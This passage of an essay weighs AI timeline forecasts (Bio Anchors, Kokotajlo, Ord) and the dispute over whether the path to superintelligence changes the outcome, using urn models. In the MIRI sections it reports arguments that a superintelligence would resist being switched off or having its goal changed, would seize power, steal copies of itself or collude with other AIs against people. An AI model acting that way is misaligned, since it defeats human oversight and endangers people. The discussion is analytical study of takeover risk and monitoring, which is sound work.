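Yudkowsky rejected the method from the start. He argued that nobody could estimate the computation needed for human-level AI from the biology of brains and worms, and that a new paradigm would probably make the calculation irrelevant. He also expected human-level AI well before 2050, and his reasoning applied the argument about several routes to the date: either existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought, or people would have thirty years to find a better one.

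Yudkowsky looks likely to be right about the date, and he used a much simpler argument. His case is weaker on the paradigm, because companies reached today's systems mostly by scaling up and improving the approach that existed in 2020. Some of his supporters reply that reasoning models were the kind of change he expected, because they improve by working on a problem for longer as well as by training with more computation. Alexander thinks this change was too small to invalidate the forecasting model, which had to cover a trillionfold increase.

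Errors in the strange anchors had a fairly small effect on the predicted date. At 3.6-fold growth a year, a requirement that is ten times too high delays the date by only 1.8 years, and a ten-year delay would take an overestimate of about 370,000 times. An error in the growth rate matters much more because it compounds every year. This addresses the objection that the model's estimate of the requirement was very rough, but not Yudkowsky's objection that any such estimate was meaningless.

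Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, complained in effect that Cotra had done the most work on the parts that mattered least. A long report can look thorough even when its answer depends on one or two guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also criticized the model for using single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. The model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

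The clearest lesson of the failure seems to be that the range of dates from Cotra's model was too narrow to reflect her stated uncertainty about algorithmic progress. If the yearly gain from algorithms could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, a trillionfold increase could take from 13 to 22 years, even with everything else fixed.

### A pathway forecast that did well

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. It is a useful test because it forecast the pathway in detail, which should be the hard part.

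Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through Kokotajlo's story with him and called it "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo expected excitement about chatbots in 2023 and training runs that cost over $100 million. He expected developers to stop relying mainly on bigger models and start having models work longer before answering, making notes to themselves. Later, several copies would work together and check one another, much as teams of agents do now. In his story, AI assistants finally became useful in 2026.

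He also made plenty of mistakes:

- American restrictions on selling chips to China came in 2022, two years earlier than in the story.
- He expected the shortage of chips to ease in 2024, but it got worse, partly because new factories took longer to build than he had assumed.
- He thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy. They mostly used programming, mathematics and web research.
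- He expected AI propaganda to divide the internet so deeply that liberals and conservatives would use separate technology. Nothing that extreme happened.
- He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but more than a billion do.

His largest mistakes were about society and factories, while the sequence of technical advances he predicted was close to what happened. Wise found that forecasts from before 1940 were also less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technology itself.

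Kokotajlo told Collier that he had worked out what people could do with existing technology and then asked what the obvious next step was. This may explain why he succeeded where longer forecasts of the pathway failed. Language models already existed in 2021, and most of the steps in the story were ways to make them more useful, so he hardly faced Popper's problem of predicting undiscovered knowledge.

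The near pathway can be easier to predict than the endpoint. Kokotajlo could foresee chatbots and agents without knowing whether they would lead to superintelligence. His method is much less useful for predicting a paradigm that nobody has discovered, and Byrnes thinks superintelligence requires one.

One successful forecast is also limited evidence of skill. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers returned to this story partly because so much of it came true. Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right. His later scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress for its first year than actually occurred.

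### Ord's case for wide uncertainty

Toby Ord thinks nobody should be confident about a narrow range of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he forecasts transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. This is more than human-level AI and somewhere on the way to superintelligence. He wrote the essay early in 2026 and gave the same middle date and range in an interview that July:

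| Time from early 2026 | Ord's chance that transformative AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% |
| 5 years | About 20% |
| About 12 years (2038) | 50% |
| 100 years | 90% |

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Anyone certain that one of them is right has to assume that the other, who is just as well informed, has made a large mistake.

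This disagreement exists partly because human-level AI has no sharp threshold. Ord compares it to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below, but as they climb, they can't say exactly when they enter it.

Ord's second reason is that individual forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI very soon. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. He considered 2028 the single most likely year, yet gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by the end of it. Surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 produced ranges that stretched from years to centuries.

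Ord gives two reasons for using wide ranges, and the record of past forecasts is a third, perhaps better than either. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true about half as often as they expected, and Bio Anchors gave too little probability to early dates. Forecasters would usually have done better if they had doubled the width of their ranges.

A wide range is harder to prove wrong than a narrow one, but less useful if the narrow one is right. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, and Ord gives 10%. If it arrives by then, that is strong evidence against Ord's forecast, because the other person gave that outcome five times as much probability. If it doesn't, that is only mild evidence in favour of Ord's forecast, because he gave that outcome 90%, nearly twice the other person's 50%.

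Ord doesn't think uncertainty is an excuse to relax. He compares a politician who picks the most convenient date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as though it won't. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts early, and defences that would take years to build in case it erupts later.

Ord's figures date from before the results of autumn 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Someone who shared his 20% chance of transformative AI within five years should probably raise it now. If such results were twice as likely when transformative AI is that close as when it isn't, the chance would rise to 33%, and if they were four times as likely, it would rise to 50%. The mathematics should change Ord's estimate less than other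 people's, because he already expected AI to do best where a computer can check the answer. METR's finding should change it more, since he had doubted that automating code would speed up AI research very much.

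## Whether the pathway changes the endpoint

Even if superintelligence is almost certain to arrive, its effect on humanity could depend on who builds it and how. Its arrival and its effect are separate endpoints. Competition between developers and the many possible routes to superintelligence are reasons to expect it to arrive, but they don't support any particular prediction about its effect.

By the early 1940s, physicists in several countries understood roughly how a nuclear bomb could work, so somebody would probably have built one within a few decades whatever happened in the war. But history could have gone very differently if Germany had built one first.

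The AI Futures Project runs a role-playing exercise based on its AI 2027 scenario. According to the AI 2027 website, most rounds end with superintelligence, but the AI follows human intentions in only some of them. Most rounds unsurprisingly reach superintelligence, because the exercise begins when AI is already greatly speeding up AI research. Whether the AI follows human intentions depends on what the players find plausible, so the variation between rounds is weak evidence about what would happen.

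### Two urns

In 1907 the physicists Tatiana and Paul Ehrenfest described a simple model of how particles spread between two containers. Imagine 100 balls in an urn with two sides. At each step, someone picks one of the balls at random and moves it to the other side. If 80 balls are on the left, there is an 80% chance that the next move takes one away from the left. The fuller side tends to lose balls, so the average difference from 50 shrinks by 2% with each move:

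| Moves | Average number on the left, starting from 100 | Starting from 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 68.2 | 53.6 |
| 100 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| 200 | 50.9 | 50.2 |

After 200 moves, the starting position hardly matters. The number on the left keeps fluctuating, but it is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time.

Pólya's urn begins with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw has a two-thirds chance of being red. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, explains that the share of red balls is certain to settle at some value, but that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so it has only a 10% chance of being between 45% and 55%.

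Early draws have the most influence on where the share settles. After *n* draws, the variance in the final share is on average 2/(*n* + 2) of what it was at the start, so the first draw removes a third of the variance and the first ten remove five-sixths. If the urn instead starts with 1,000 balls of each colour, one more ball hardly changes the mix, and the share has about a 93% chance of settling between 48% and 52%.

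A small change to the rules can change where an urn ends up. In Friedman's urn, every draw adds balls of both colours. In Pemantle's example, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. That one ball guarantees that the mix eventually approaches half and half, but very slowly. After *n* draws, the distance from one half is roughly proportional to *n*^(−2/1001), so halving it takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws. If the urn started with one ball of each colour, someone who watched it for a lifetime would almost always see it stay nearly all one colour, so the eventual half-and-half mix is useless as a forecast of what they would see.

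*Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* reports that the economist Arthur used urn models like Pólya's and Friedman's to study how industries grow and how market shares settle. If each success makes the next one much more likely, one competitor can take the whole market. *The three faces of entropy for complex systems* (2017) calls this "winner takes all" and notes that when the reinforcement is moderate, random early events decide whether it happens.

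### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect one outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

They argue that to be useful for long tasks, an AI has to keep working towards a result when something gets in the way. People can get in the way by switching it off or changing its goal, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources. A weak AI that resisted people would be a nuisance, but they think a superintelligence would win.

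They also think developers can't choose the goal reliably. Training adjusts a network until it behaves well, which may not give it the goal its developers intended. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up craving sweet and fatty food. Those cravings led them to nutritious food until they invented junk food. Developers usually improve AI by fixing failures after they happen, but nobody could do that after a failure that killed everyone.

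On this view, it makes little difference how AI reaches superintelligence. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the speed of the change "doesn’t affect the outcome". They think a sudden jump is fairly likely, and compare it to adding uranium to a pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one more on average, but grows out of control if it releases slightly more than one. They think a gradual rise would be just as deadly, but that the chance of a sudden one is a reason to act early.

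Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes a passage from their book that seems to conflict with this. The passage says that if evolution ran again in very similar circumstances, it would produce "a wildly different result". If training is like evolution, a superintelligence's goals should depend heavily on accidents during training.

But unpredictable goals could still lead to a predictable outcome. Nobody can predict the share of red balls that Pólya's urn will settle on, but there is a 98% chance that it will be outside the range of 72% to 74%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals that would leave people alive and well are a similarly small part of the possibilities.

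Whether they are right depends on how big the target is and how well developers can aim at it. Someone who started Pólya's urn with 7,300 red balls and 2,700 black would hit that narrow target about 98% of the time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, test the model and make changes. MIRI answers that tests show only how a model behaves, so developers could miss the target and believe they had hit it.

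### The dispute over the years in between

One critic, in a comment on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, accepts that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the steps before them. Chemists, for example, can often predict the stable products of a reaction without being able to observe the short-lived molecules that form on the way, but they have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect the reaction to settle. The critic has seen no compelling argument that AI has a predictable outcome that "depends very little on how the technology is developed". Even if there is such an outcome, someone would still have to show that it is extinction. The critic thinks that, without a global pause, the chance of extinction from AI this century is below 20%.

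Some people who think an AI takeover is quite possible believe the pathway matters. In the discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem*, several argued that AI might be roughly as good as people at software, AI research and computer security for a few years before it became far better. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that already had those systems. One critic estimated that three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely.

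In those years, AI could do much of the safety research, if it were trustworthy enough to use. Governments would have time to pass laws, and might be more willing to after smaller disasters. Kraus suggests that cheap AI models could check other AIs' memories and messages for signs of malice. Companies could also make it harder for an AI to steal a copy of itself.

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to discover how to control a superintelligence would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Safety research is therefore hard to check. If AI judgement still lags behind AI ability at checkable tasks during the extra years, AI might speed up the building of superintelligence more than the research that makes it safe.

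Understanding AI expects that the first superhuman AI will be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people and that rival companies will catch up within months, so people could use the second-best AI to defend against the best. The review also notes that brilliant physicists and codebreakers helped the Allies win the Second World War without taking power from less brilliant politicians, who controlled the resources. But those scientists were mostly on the politicians' side, and they couldn't make thousands of copies of themselves.

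Rival AIs would help most if they had different faults. If three AIs each had an independent 50% chance of being trustworthy, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one was. If every company used the same flawed training method, so that the three were either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy, the chance would be only 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that the AIs could cooperate with one another and leave people out.

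MIRI's defenders say that more time doesn't remove the central difficulty. They compare AI to a baby dragon that will one day be able to burn down the city that raised it. Its keepers can learn a lot while it is small, but their methods have to work on the first try once it is big enough to kill them, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. A critic replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions doesn't by itself show that a method will fail.

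One defender imagines that two dozen things change between AI that can't kill everyone and AI that can. Developers notice early signs of 12 and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. The table adds invented risks to this example. It assumes that developers deal perfectly with everything they expect and that each surprise has the same independent chance of being fatal:

| Chance that each surprise is fatal | Chance of survival with 6 surprises | With 24 surprises |
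|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 79% |
| 10% | 53% | 8% |
| 30% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 2% | Almost none |

The defender meant the example to show that careful preparation would still fail, and it would if each surprise were very dangerous. But if each has a 10% chance of being fatal, preparing for 18 of the 24 changes raises the chance of survival from 8% to 53%. So the dragon argument shows that a dangerous first test is unavoidable, but the pathway could still greatly change the odds of passing it.

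### How the world reacted in 2026

The same defender doubts that any real society would prepare so carefully. Kraus disagrees and thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sometimes assumes that people will sleepwalk into superintelligence. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, but its makers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful AI laws. In December 2025, Kraus found this combination seriously implausible.

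A mathematician has since proved the hypothesis with Claude's help, and the world at the time looked different from Sable's. METR had just examined Anthropic, employees of AI companies had asked for ways to pace AI research, and Anthropic delayed its next model. So Kraus was right that people would be paying attention, although none of this has slowed AI much. The comparison is imperfect because Sable is far more capable than Claude, which needed the mathematician's guidance.

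People disagree about how much more warning to wait for. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer says the book under review barely defends its assumption that waiting for further warnings makes no sense. If a company might reach superintelligence overnight, it would be too risky to wait for proof of the danger. But the reviewer thinks the book's case for such a sudden jump is its weakest part.

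### Lock-in

Some effects of the pathway might last for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill argues this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), against the view that, short of extinction, the effects of present actions will eventually fade. On that view, history is like the Ehrenfest urn, where the starting position soon stops mattering.

MacAskill uses a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature doesn't have to exist yet. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its government might keep changing for centuries, but the range of likely futures could already be narrower.

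Rulers have never had this much control over the future because they die, they can't choose their successors' values exactly, and unexpected events upset their plans. Forethought summarises an argument from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that AGI could remove these limits. A government that dominated the world could try to make a constitution permanent in four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
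2. Give it the power to do so, for example by making every military and police AI obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of it in several places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that newer versions still have the same goals.

A government wouldn't need to do all this at once. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and the risk halves each period even though the periods get longer. They would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

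Lock-in could also happen without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that settle them first could keep them indefinitely.

MacAskill expects the variance in how valuable the future will be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement, and he isn't confident that the events that could cause lock-in will happen.

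The four-step plan assumes that people can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people can't do this, the AI would lock in its own goals instead. The plan also has no precedent, since no past government has lasted forever. MacAskill replies that history may be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy illustrates why constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in the future, but it doesn't show that history is about to settle.

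How much the pathway matters also depends on how precisely someone describes the endpoint. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. So this century may have much less effect on whether the Earth has a civilisation in the distant future than on whether that civilisation is human.

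### Evidence that could tell the urns apart

Superintelligence will arrive at most once, and a single outcome can't show whether it was inevitable. If the share of red balls in an urn settles at 60%, that result might have been inevitable or due to luck. To tell which, people have to run the process several times or understand its rules.

Developers can repeat the process with weaker AI by training many models with different methods, data and random starting points, then seeing how each behaves when it has a chance to gain power or avoid correction. If the models became more alike as they became more capable, AI would resemble the Ehrenfest urn. This would support Yudkowsky and Soares if the models increasingly resisted control, and their critics if the models increasingly did what developers intended. If small early differences in training persisted or grew, AI would be more like Pólya's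 urn, and developers' early choices would matter a great deal.

The rules of AI development can also provide evidence. If each model helps to write the training material for the next, a trait could spread across generations, as a colour does in Pólya's urn. If developers test every new model against the same independent standard and correct any differences, early accidents should matter less. But Friedman's urn shows that a very weak correction might take too long to help.

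Another test is whether safety methods keep working. In the discussion of *The Problem*, one critic said that if methods for stopping AI from cheating on its tasks worked well, and kept working until AI could basically replace AI researchers, the critic would expect them to work for a model with about ten times the effective compute too. A defender of MIRI asked how many new failures people would have to see before they expected another. Developers could test both views by writing down, before each new model, which problems they expect and which methods should prevent them. A gradual pathway would look much safer if the number of serious surprises fell steadily with each model. If the number stayed the same, developers would be learning less from the extra years than the critics hope.

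Yudkowsky and Soares could also make their forecast easier to test by predicting more of what happens before superintelligence. A commenter on MIRI's strategy pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where it will be on the way, even without knowing its colour. The same discussion included a prediction that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of how to align AI. Many people who reject MIRI's conclusion would agree with that prediction, so its coming true would do little to show who is right.

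Daniel Kokotajlo replied there that the critics have the same problem. If two theories predict the same events until a certain date, neither is more testable than the other before then. To make progress, both sides would have to find a nearer-term question they disagree about, such as how many surprises the next few models will bring.
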